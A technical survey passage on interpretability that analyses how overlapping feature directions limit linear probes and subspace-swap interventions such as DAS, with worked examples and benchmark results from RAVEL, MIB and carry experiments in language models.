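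Suppose we draw a graph with a line between the two features of every such pair. Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least $2km$ lines, so some probe $b_i$ overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign. If exactly those $k$ features are active, feature $i$ is absent but its probe's reading is off by more than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the requirement.

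The bound concerns all $m$ features together. The proof shows that *some* feature is unreadable on *some* input, but that feature need not be the variable a researcher is looking for.

### Why an activation function doesn't help in the worst case

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds if features are either 0 or 1 and a decoder need only determine which are active, by comparing each probe's reading with a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help, because neither can reverse the order of two readings. If an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can separate them correctly, before or after these steps.

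In the two-feature example, however, a ReLU raised $R^2$ from one half to almost 1. That result is an average over inputs, and it is high because the ReLU decoder fails when both features are active, which is rare. A guarantee for every 2-sparse input allows no failures, and no decoder can meet it here because the state is the same when both features are active as when neither is.

If at most one feature is active, the ReLU recovers its value exactly, but it doesn't tell apart any inputs that a linear probe confuses. The raw reading for $f_1$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 or −1 when it is absent, so a linear probe with a threshold of ½ already separates the two cases. The ReLU only improves the recovered value, by turning −1 into 0. Elhage and colleagues describe this as making negative interference "free" when only one feature is active.

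### Typical inputs

The lower bound comes from an input whose $k$ active features all interfere with one probe in the same direction. Few real inputs are likely to be like this. Overlaps between random directions are about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size and have random signs, so $k$ of them add up to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $k/\sqrt{n}$ if all the signs matched. Keeping $\sqrt{k/n}$ below a fixed tolerance requires a width proportional to $k$ rather than $k^2$.

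Vompa makes this precise. Choose which $k$ features are active, then draw the feature directions at random. Without noise, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The formula implies that most random sets of directions work for most inputs, but not that one set works for every input. The lower bound rules out such a set once $k$ is large enough.

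Because a trained network has only one set of directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues hold the directions fixed, activate features at random, and ask whether a ReLU decoder can identify the active ones. If the directions are spread evenly and have low coherence, the decoder can handle up to about $n/\log m$ active features. In the worst case, their guarantee covers only about $\sqrt{n}$ active features, even when the directions meet the Welch bound exactly.

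Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found the exact threshold for random directions and random binary inputs, in the limit of large $k$ and much larger $m$. Probes along the feature directions, followed by one common threshold, classify every feature correctly once the width exceeds

$$k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2,$$

and below it they almost certainly make a mistake somewhere. For comparison, they cite an earlier result that $\ell_1$ minimization recovers a typical nonnegative sparse list at a width of about $2k\ln(m/k)$. The table applies these results to a million features with 20 active, this time with the constants included.

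| Decoder | Inputs | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, error below ½ | every 20-sparse input | 88,000 is enough |
| Linear probes, error below ½ | one set of active features, 99% of random draws of directions | 3,060 is enough |
| Linear probes and a threshold | random binary inputs | about 1,190 |
| $\ell_1$ minimization | typical nonnegative inputs | about 430 |

On typical inputs, then, the advantage of sparse recovery over linear probes is a factor of two or three. It disappears in the limit where $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, because both formulas then approach $2k\ln m$. In practice, the factor can still determine whether a layer is wide enough. With 100 active features, the required width is about 6,900 by the threshold formula and about 1,840 by the $\ell_1$ formula, so a layer of width 4,096 would be wide enough for $\ell_1$ decoding but too narrow for thresholding.

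Whether a feature counts as "linearly readable" also depends on how readability is measured. Take a layer of width $n = 4{,}096$ that stores $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ independent, equally common features, of which about 20 are active on any input. A linear probe's error is typically around $\sqrt{20/4096} = 0.07$, so a threshold of ½ almost never misclassifies a feature. But each feature is active on only one input in 50,000, so its variance is about 0.00002, while the probe's squared error is about 0.005. The probe's $R^2$ is therefore far below zero, and even the best linear decoder has an average $R^2$ of at most $n/m$, or 0.4%. A rare feature can thus fail the test for linear superposition even though a linear probe with a threshold detects it almost perfectly, so a low $R^2$ is weak evidence that such a feature is missing.

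### New combinations of features

Average-case results depend on which features tend to occur together, and a probe fitted to data can exploit those patterns. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic states with known directions. They trained probes to detect whether one feature exceeded 0.5, then tested them on combinations of active features withheld from training. With up to 500 features, linear probes scored about 83%. A sparse decoder that had to learn the directions scored 92%, and one given the true directions scored about 97% at every size up to 10,000 features.

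The failure occurs because, if feature 1 appears only alongside feature 2 in training, a probe can score well by partly tracking feature 2. It then makes errors when feature 1 appears with feature 3. On text classification with the language model Gemma-2-2B, with no combinations withheld, the sparse decoder beat linear probes by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so linear reading seems to lose little on ordinary data. But swaps often deliberately create unusual combinations by placing a value from one input among features from another, and the later layers then have to read the result.

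### What the next layer can read

The main argument for linear methods is that the network reads linearly too. A typical layer multiplies the incoming state by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity, so each neuron first computes a linear function of the state, as a linear probe does. Elhage and colleagues argue that a neuron in the next layer can therefore "select" a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it couldn't do with a nonlinear code. If the next layer has to use a variable immediately, linear methods are appropriate, and a nonlinear decoder might only add information that the layer can't use.

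The argument is sound for one neuron that has to detect one feature. The result on activation functions strengthens it, since a neuron with a bias and a ReLU can reliably detect a feature only if some linear probe with a threshold can.

It covers only part of a network's computation, though. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many probes as neurons, so it can't read out a million features one by one. Many of its neurons presumably compute something from several features at once, which can take more width than reading them. When $m = k^4$, Li and colleagues find that threshold probes can read every feature at a width of $18k\ln k$, but computing the logical "and" of every pair directly from the state takes a width of $50k\ln k$.

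A network can also use several layers to read a feature that a single threshold cannot. Suppose a single neuron stores two features, each 0 or 1, as $h = f_1 + 2f_2$. The state is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and $f_2$ is active exactly when $h$ exceeds 1.5. But $f_1$ is active at 1 and 3 and inactive at 0 and 2, so no threshold on $h$ can isolate it. If the features are independent and each is active half the time, the best linear decoder explains only a fifth of the variance of $f_1$. Two layers can read it perfectly if the first determines $f_2$ and the second subtracts $2f_2$ from $h$. A transformer is well suited to this because each layer adds its output to a running state, which gives later layers access to both $h$ and the decoded $f_2$.

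Some sparse decoders work on the same principle. *Matching pursuit* finds the feature that best fits the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoders, which would let them use features that no single linear reading can recover. It is unknown whether language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection speculative. Recurrent networks get their extra steps by applying the same layer repeatedly.

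Decoding over several layers would complicate the interpretation of a swap experiment. In the network with $h = f_1 + 2f_2$, the first state is a single number, so any swap that transplants $f_1$ also transplants $f_2$. Two layers later, each feature may have its own neuron, and a swap can then move either one alone. The first state already holds $f_1$ in a form that takes two steps to read, but a researcher who ran DAS at each layer would see the IIA for $f_1$ rise and might conclude that the network computes $f_1$ between those layers.

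## What a subspace swap does when features overlap

When feature directions overlap, a swap may pick up other features when it reads the source state, and may leave out part of the target when it writes to the base state. If states follow the additive model, we can calculate both errors exactly.

### The error formula

Suppose the causal variable is a single feature $i$. Let $D_j$ be the value of feature $j$ on the source input minus its value on the base input, so that $h_s - h_b = \sum_j D_j a_j$. The ideal edit gives feature $i$ its source value and changes nothing else:

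$$h_{\text{ideal}} = h_b + D_i a_i.$$

This is the state the network would produce for an input that had the source's value of feature $i$ and the base's value of every other feature. The swap instead produces $h_b + \sum_j D_j P a_j$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{ideal}} = -D_i (I - P)a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_j P a_j.$$

The first term, the *target left behind*, is the part of feature $i$'s direction outside the subspace, so the swap doesn't write it. The sum, *other features carried along*, contains the parts of other features' directions inside the subspace.

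The part of the target left behind is at right angles to the subspace, and the part of other differences carried along lies within it, so these two errors can't cancel. The squared length of the total error is the sum of their squared lengths. Adding dimensions to the subspace never increases the first error and never decreases the second. With no subspace, the swap misses the entire target, and with whole-state patching, it carries along every other difference between the two inputs.

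If the features can change independently, a subspace of any size can give an exact swap of feature $i$ for every pair of inputs only if $a_i$ is orthogonal to the direction of every other feature that varies. For a pair that differs only in feature $i$, the swap is exact only if $a_i$ lies inside the subspace. For a pair that differs only in feature $j$, it is exact only if $Pa_j = 0$, which means that $a_j$ is orthogonal to the whole subspace and therefore to $a_i$. When $a_i$ is orthogonal to all the other directions, swapping along $a_i$ alone is exact.

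A feature with the same value in the base and the source has $D_j = 0$, so it drops out of the formula however much its direction overlaps with $a_i$. Features that change together can also overlap with $a_i$ without a net effect on the swap, if their contributions cancel. For a swap along $a_1$, this happens when features 2 and 3 always change by the same amount and their overlaps with $a_1$ are equal and opposite.

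### Three directions in a plane

The three unit directions at 120 degrees show both errors at work. In coordinates, they are

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Only feature 2 is active in the base input, and only feature 1 is active in the source, each with value 1. Transplanting feature 1 into the base should give a state with both active, $a_1 + a_2$. The table compares this state with the results of several swaps. The readings are inner products with the three directions, followed by a ReLU.

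| Edit | New state | Readings | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Ideal edit | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Swap along $a_1$ | (1.00, 0.87) | (1, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 |
| Swap along the line orthogonal to $a_2$ | (0.25, 1.30) | (0.25, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Swap along the line midway between those two | (0.68, 1.18) | (0.68, 0.68, 0) | 0.37 |
| Whole-state patching | (1.00, 0.00) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

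Even the ideal edit gives readings of only 0.5, because two features are active. The right standard for a swap is therefore the state the network itself would have produced, not a reading of 1 for each active feature. Someone who looked only at feature 1's reading would prefer the swap along $a_1$, which gives a reading of 1, to the correct state.

The swap along $a_1$ replaces all of the target, but it also replaces feature 2's contribution along $a_1$. That contribution is −0.5 in the base state and absent in the source state. Removing it makes the swap move the state by $1.5a_1$ instead of $a_1$, which gives $1.5a_1 + a_2$.

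Swapping along the line orthogonal to $a_2$ has the opposite problem. It picks up nothing from feature 2, but it can't write the part of $a_1$ that lies along $a_2$. That part is $-0.5a_2$, and leaving it out is the same as adding half a unit of feature 2, so the result is $a_1 + 1.5a_2$. Failing to write the whole target can therefore look like damage to a different feature. This also happened in the earlier example of two features in a plane, where swapping along the probe for the first feature lowered the second from 1 to 0.4.

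The line midway between the two, 15 degrees from $a_1$, has the smallest error for this pair. But if feature 3 is active in the base instead of feature 2, the best line is 15 degrees on the other side of $a_1$. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both pairs, the line with the smallest mean squared error is $a_1$, and its error is 0.5 on each pair.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

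An oblique edit reads with a probe $b_i$ and writes along $a_i$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle b_i,\ h_s - h_b\rangle\, a_i, \qquad \langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1.$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines DAS with any invertible matrix. Under this definition, the swap reads values with the rows of the matrix and writes them with the columns of its inverse.

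In the 120-degree example, the probe $b_1 = (1, 0.58)$ has inner product 1 with $a_1$ and 0 with $a_2$. Its inner products with the source and the base differ by exactly 1, and the edit produces the correct state $a_1 + a_2$. The edit works for every source-base pair in which feature 3 stays off.

If feature 3 varies, the edit can fail because the inner product of $b_1$ with $a_3$ is −1. Suppose the source has features 1 and 3 active and the base still has only feature 2. The contributions of features 1 and 3 cancel in the probe's reading, so the edit changes nothing. The ordinary swap along $a_1$ is exact on this pair because the errors from features 2 and 3 cancel. An oblique edit can therefore do worse than an ordinary swap on some inputs, even when its probe perfectly ignores one competing feature.

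No other probe can fix this, because the three directions sum to zero. Any probe whose inner product with $a_1$ is 1 therefore has inner products with $a_2$ and $a_3$ that sum to −1. Probing along $a_1$ splits this interference equally between the two features, while $b_1$ puts all of it on feature 3. In general, an exact oblique edit exists if and only if $a_i$ is not a weighted sum of the other varying features' directions, which is a much weaker requirement than orthogonality.

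Oblique edits also amplify interference from features that the probe was not built to exclude. If two unit directions have cosine similarity $c$, the shortest probe whose inner product is 1 with the first and 0 with the second has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This length is about 1.15 at a cosine of −0.5 (120 degrees), 2 at 0.87 and 7 at 0.99. A longer probe picks up proportionally more from directions unrelated to either feature.

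In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried using oblique edits to *steer* Llama 2 7B Chat, which means changing its behaviour by editing its states. They computed each trait's direction as the difference between the model's average state on answers that show the trait and its average state on answers that don't. The directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Their method converts a state into one coordinate per trait, sets the coordinates to the desired values, and converts back. This requires the trait directions to be linearly independent.

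Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the setting of another. Over pairs of traits with similarities from 0.62 to 0.87, the average variation was 1.51 when they added multiples of the two directions and 0.83 with the oblique edit. Part of this improvement comes from setting a coordinate to a fixed value instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. They also set the traits one after the other with ordinary projections. The trait set last then varied by only 0.36, but the one set first varied by 0.98 because the second edit partly undid the first. With the oblique edit, the order didn't matter, as expected from the algebra, but the average variation was no lower than with ordinary projections. They suspect that some of their training examples showed both traits at once. If so, the estimated directions mix the traits, and no choice of probe would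 fully separate them.

The right probe doesn't determine which vector to add to the state. Any vector $v$ with $\langle b_i, v\rangle = 1$ changes the reading by the right amount, but different choices have different effects on everything else. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied this choice at a model's last layer, where the state directly determines the probabilities of the next word. They took a probe for whether a verb is in the third person and added it to the state of Gemma-3-4B, partway through a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". This raised the probability of "to", which is unrelated to the concept.

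Their alternative, *dual steering*, moves the average output vector along the probe. Each candidate word has an output vector, and the average weights these vectors by the words' current probabilities. This method shifted probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Park and colleagues proved that it reaches a given probe reading with the least change to other properties of the output, under an assumption about how the concept combines with those properties. For a small edit, this means writing along $C^{-1}b_i$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Since $C$ depends on the current probabilities, the best direction to write along changes from state to state, which no fixed projection can reproduce. The proof does not extend to earlier layers, where most swaps take place.

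### Orthogonality, linearity and the number of coordinates

Three restrictions on subspace swaps are easy to confuse, and removing one leaves the others in place.

*Orthogonality* forces the swap to read and write along the same directions. Oblique edits remove this restriction and are still linear.

*Linearity* means that the probe's weights stay the same whichever features are active. In the 120-degree example, these fixed weights prevent an exact edit once all three features vary. If we instead read feature 1 in both states with a ReLU, and add the difference between the readings times $a_1$ to the base, the edit is exact for every pair of inputs with at most one active feature each. Only the reading is nonlinear, since the edit still adds a multiple of $a_1$.

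In a layer with $n$ coordinates, oblique edits can change at most $n$ features exactly, whatever the other features do. Each such feature has a probe that gives 1 on its own direction and 0 on every other feature's direction, so the directions of these features are linearly independent. If the layer stores more than $n$ features, the limit is $n - 1$, because the remaining features occupy at least one dimension on which all of these probes give 0.

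If each variable needed its own coordinate, an invertible nonlinear map would not remove this limit, because it still turns $n$ numbers into $n$ numbers. The ReLU readings avoid the limit by producing three values from a two-dimensional state, but those values are correct only for some combinations of features. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes the mismatch using three concepts stored in a plane. The possible settings of the three concepts form a three-dimensional space, but the states form a two-dimensional one, so joint interventions on the concepts can't correspond one-to-one with states.

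The same limit applies to variables that each take up several dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained small attention heads, which compare a query vector with each token's key vector to select the tokens a transformer draws information from. The heads had to find one of 16 items, identified by two independent variables with known numbers of dimensions. When the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the researchers could recover each variable's size and a subspace for it. They then exchanged the projections of two items' keys onto both subspaces, using the same formula as a subspace swap, and all of the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

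When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head mixed their components, and the method no longer recovered their sizes. With discrete variables, the heads still solved the task with 99% accuracy, so a network can use two variables reliably without giving them separate subspaces.

### How large the error can be

An oblique edit that writes along a unit direction $a_i$ has no target left behind, so its error has length

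$$\Big|\sum_{j \neq i} D_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle\Big|.$$

If feature values lie between 0 and 1 and each input has at most $k$ active features, then at most $2k$ features differ between the base and the source, each by at most 1. The error is therefore at most $2k\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap $|\langle b_i, a_j\rangle|$. This is twice the bound for reading a feature, because a swap depends on readings of two states. An ordinary swap along $a_i$ is the case $b_i = a_i$.

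In a layer of width 4,096, this halves the number of features that can be active with a guaranteed error of at most ½, from 32 to 16. On typical inputs the error is much smaller. If 40 features differ and their overlaps of about 1/64 have random signs, the error is about 0.1, compared with a worst case of 0.63.

Swapping a wider subspace carries along more of the other features. A subspace of $r$ dimensions with no special relation to those features captures, on average, a fraction $r/n$ of the squared length of each of their directions. In Alpaca, the learned subspaces took up 5–10% of the state. If 40 nearly orthogonal unit features differed between two inputs, an unrelated subspace of that size would carry along a vector of length 1.4 to 2, longer than any single feature's direction. Yet the swaps in Alpaca reached an IIA of 0.86 to 0.90, which suggests that they benefited from at least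 one of the conditions below.

### When swaps succeed despite superposition

**Few features vary across the pairs.** Researchers usually build inputs from a template, so the base and source share a topic, language and sentence structure. Features that represent these properties contribute nothing to the error, even if their directions have a component in the subspace. The algorithm's other variables still have to vary, or patching the whole state would also pass the test, but the thousands of features outside the algorithm can stay fixed.

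The drawback is that the result holds only for that template. If a subspace found with English prompts overlaps with the direction for "the text is in French", swaps between English prompts cannot reveal the overlap, but a swap between an English and a French prompt would carry over part of the language feature. Testing a learned subspace on pairs that vary more features therefore directly checks for hidden overlap.

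In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested whether smaller overlaps make edits more reliable. They used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, penalized overlap between the directions, and fine-tuned the model with the autoencoder in place. They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another in 30 arithmetic problems, testing 3,960 combinations of names and problem. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the model's answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one.

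The evidence on side effects is weaker. The edited answers shared slightly more of their wording with the originals under the strongest penalty than under no penalty (77% against 76%), but they shared less under the two milder penalties. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly, although a person's name shouldn't affect the arithmetic anyway.

Miller and colleagues also proved a bound on a different error, which affects even the ideal edit. If the network reads along the feature directions, changing feature $i$ by $\delta$ shifts the reading of every other feature $j$ by $\delta\langle a_j, a_i\rangle$. For random inputs with $k$ active features of variance $\sigma^2$, their bound on the resulting output error is proportional to the average squared overlap times $(k\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$. The $k\sigma^2$ term comes from interference that is present without any edit. An edit of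 ordinary size therefore adds about as much to the bound as one more active feature, but an edit many times larger than the feature's normal values can account for most of it.

**Later layers tolerate the error.** If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and $We = 0$ for the error $e$, the layer's output is the same as after an ideal edit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a second case, in which later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, so a swap can change its size without affecting them. A threshold can have a similar effect. In the 120-degree example, suppose the next layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.4. The swap along the midway line gives readings of 0.68 and 0.68, so the layer would respond as it does to the correct state. After a swap along either of the other two lines,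 it would miss one of the features.

Language models seem to have some of this tolerance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs (2024)* gradually changed the residual stream, a transformer's running state, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The model's predictions barely changed within large regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs (2026)* reports that this robustness depends on direction, so an error's length alone does not determine whether it matters.

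Tolerance can also make a swap fail. If small movements have no effect, a swap that leaves much of the target unchanged may not affect the output, and the IIA will be low even though the subspace contains part of the variable. A model that tolerates small errors on ordinary states also may not tolerate larger ones. In the 120-degree example, no combination of feature values between 0 and 1 produces a state longer than 1, but the swaps along $a_1$ and along the line orthogonal to $a_2$ both produce states of length 1.32. The later layers never receive such states on ordinary inputs, and the swap may activate neurons that are otherwise inactive.

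**The overlap is within one variable's own subspace.** If a causal variable corresponds to a group of features $G$, the swap should transplant all of them, and the error becomes

$$-(I-P)\sum_{i \in G} D_i a_i + P\sum_{j \notin G} D_j a_j.$$

Overlaps between members of the group don't appear in this formula. The swap is exact if the subspace contains all of the group's directions and is orthogonal to the directions of all other features that vary.

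*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The superposition is therefore within each variable, not between the two. If the base is rock and heads and the source is paper and tails, swapping the plane gives exactly paper and heads. Swapping only along the "paper" direction, to transplant that feature alone, would produce the errors described above.

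Ivanov and colleagues find such groups with the *frame operator*, the matrix $F = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top$. Its eigenspaces, the subspaces in which $F$ multiplies every vector by the same number, are orthogonal to each other. In the example, $F$ multiplies vectors in the plane by 1.5 and vectors along the line by 2, so the eigenspaces separate the two games without anyone labeling the features. But the separation can be too coarse. Two orthogonal planes with three such directions each would both have eigenvalue 1.5, so they would form a single four-dimensional eigenspace.

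They also prove when every feature lies within a single eigenspace. Define a feature's share of a dimension as

$$\frac{\|a_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. The share is 2/3 for each of rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for each of heads and tails, for a total of 3. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions that the directions span, and if it reaches that number, no feature is spread over several eigenspaces. In 3,200 training runs of toy networks with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the total came close to this maximum, although a few features were spread out when activity was very sparse.

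It is unclear how far this helps with swaps in language models. Ivanov and colleagues checked the condition only in toy networks with independent features, so the features that shared an eigenspace did not belong to a common variable. They distinguish overlap that reflects a relationship, as among the days of the week, from overlap that only saves space. A network might store "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" in the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. Swapping that whole subspace would transfer both, so a researcher still has to check which features share it.

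## Where subspace swaps work in language models

A swap may also change features that its task doesn't depend on, and researchers can only detect this by repeating the swap on prompts that ask about those features. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark based on this test and uses it to compare DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap.

### Changing one fact about a city

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If a subspace holds the continent, swapping it at the last token of the city's name should make the model answer "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

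The *Cause* score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's answer about the target attribute. The *Iso* score is the share after which it still gives the base's answer about some other attribute. The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues kept entities and prompts for which Llama 2 7B usually gives the right answer, and tested each method on entities or prompt templates held out from training.

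Only an overall score well above 50 shows that a method has separated the target attribute from the rest. Leaving the state unchanged gives an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0, for an average of about 50. A swap that replaced every attribute would also average 50.

*Multi-task DAS* trains a subspace to change the target attribute and leave the others unchanged. Ordinary DAS learns only from swaps that should change the target, so its loss doesn't penalize a subspace that also carries other attributes. The multi-task version adds a loss for each of the other attributes, which is low when the model keeps its answer for the base input. The table gives results on unseen entities.

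| Method | Overall score, all entity types | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 42 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 24 | 82 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 46 | 52 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 61 | 53 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 73 | 51 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 57 | 90 |

Whole-state patching scores below 50 because it doesn't always change the target. Its Cause and Iso scores add up to 81, so on average it changed the target in at most 81% of cases. Some of the information presumably reaches the answer through other tokens, which a swap at this one position doesn't change.

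Swapping the subspace found by ordinary DAS changed a city's country 84% of the time but left the city's other attributes unchanged only 30% of the time. The subspace found by multi-task DAS changed the country less often, 66% of the time, but left the other attributes unchanged 83% of the time. Both methods swap an orthogonal subspace, so a linear subspace that isolated the country much better was available. Ordinary DAS missed it largely because its training objective didn't reward leaving the other attributes unchanged.

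The cleaner subspace also changed the target attribute less often. Overlapping feature directions would produce this trade-off, but the attributes are also related in the world. A city's country largely determines its language, and timezone labels often begin with a continent, as in "America/Chicago". A model that changed the continent and kept the timezone would give inconsistent answers.

Latitude and longitude are harder to explain this way, since Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair. They were still as hard to separate as country and language for all five methods that learned from labels. The agreement between methods suggests that the difficulty lies in how Llama stores these attributes, at least as far as linear methods can detect.

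The difficulty also depends on the layer. For the country subspace, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. A network that takes several layers to decode overlapping features would show this pattern, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one neuron. Iso may equally have risen because the model looks up more facts about the city in those layers.

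### Where a good probe or a high Cause score misleads

Linear probes at layer 7 predicted the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy. The probe in the table is designed to find the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest to predict linearly. Swapping the continent subspace it found changed the answer only 21% of the time, compared with 86% for the subspace found by DAS. The swaps were made at layer 16, so the comparison with the probe accuracy isn't exact, but it illustrates that a variable can be easy to read even when swapping the subspace a probe finds often fails to change it.

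The results were worse for people and words. The best Cause score for a laureate's birth year was 2% on unseen laureates. Huang and colleagues' linear probes predicted birth years perfectly on unseen prompt templates but with only 1% accuracy on unseen laureates. With 600 laureates and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can learn to recognize each person. Success on new prompts about the same entities is therefore weaker evidence for a shared "birth year" subspace than success on new entities.

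With verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92% of cases but left the other attributes unchanged in only 12%. Forming the past tense requires identifying the verb, so the swap probably copied the verb's identity, along with its meaning and pronunciation. When multi-task training penalized this, the swap changed the past tense in only 1% of cases. The multi-task version's overall score for verbs was 49.5, no better than leaving the state unchanged.

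### Learned directions, neurons and SAE features

The causal variable track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes the city attributes and adds variables from algorithms. The tasks for these added variables are multiple-choice questions, school science questions, arithmetic, and sentences in which the model must name the indirect object. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. To enter a method, a researcher supplies a featurizer for the state and specifies which of the resulting coordinates hold the variable. The main score is IIA.

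All the methods in the next table use the causal model's labels, but only DAS uses them to learn its directions. DAS can therefore fit its directions to the quantity that the benchmark measures. The other methods start from coordinates fixed without the labels, such as neurons, principal components or SAE features, and use the labels to train a mask that selects which coordinates to swap.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) compares MIB's published scores with those of its own method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*. This method models the states as thousands of clusters, each with a centre and ten directions along which its members vary.

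| Model and variable | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Clusters | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 69.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 65.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 82.1 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 78.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
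| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 63.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 60.4 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

DAS beats the mask over neurons in every row, by between 3 and 17 points. Its best results are for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the variable that the earlier example with differently labelled options separated from the answer letter. An IIA of 92% on such an abstract variable is probably the clearest success for linear swaps in these tests. (Some nonlinear featurizers have since done substantially better on this track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).)

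The SAE results are more surprising because SAEs are supposed to undo superposition. Neurons score 3 to 17 points higher than SAE features in six of the eight rows, and at most 2 points lower in the other two. Extra supervision can't explain this, since both methods get the same kind of mask. Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE scores varied a lot, sometimes approaching the best method and sometimes the worst.

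These models may still use superposition, since an SAE could fail here for other reasons. It could split the variable across many features, lack a good match for the variable in its dictionary, or reconstruct the state imperfectly. But the result does undermine the assumption that coordinates learned to describe states sparsely will also be good coordinates for swaps.

The cluster method did nearly as well as DAS on the city attributes and slightly better on continents. However, Shafran and colleagues scored it on validation data, so a lead of a point or two means little. In Gemma, they repeated the test using only the cluster centres. The scores for the city attributes barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. Cities on different continents seem to lie in different regions of the state space, and moving a state from one region to another is enough to change the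 answer. If the regions are well separated, a linear subspace can also distinguish them, which would explain why DAS does well on the same variable. For answer position, the model evidently relies on smaller differences within a region.

### The carry in addition

MIB's arithmetic task targets the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when two digits add up to ten or more. Schoolbook addition needs this variable, but researchers have had trouble locating it.

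In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for arithmetic carries in two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one at the end of training. Linear probes could read the carries in both, with similar accuracy at most layers. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to swap subspaces between pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should change only that column's digit. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the full predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one.

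Those figures come from a strict test, because a swap that changes the right digit but damages another counts as a failure. Even so, the better of the two versions did poorly, succeeding only eight times out of 64. Steering along the probe directions didn't control the carry either. Replacing the entire state at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation also failed to control it, and never gave the full predicted answer.

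A nonlinear code could explain why DAS failed, but Dalton rightly notes that the experiments don't rule out other explanations. The carry might be spread over more positions than the swap covered, or the training might have found a bad subspace. The model might also add numbers without using a carry. There would then be no carry variable to transplant, even though a probe could still compute the carry's value from other information in the state.

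### Looking for subspaces without labels

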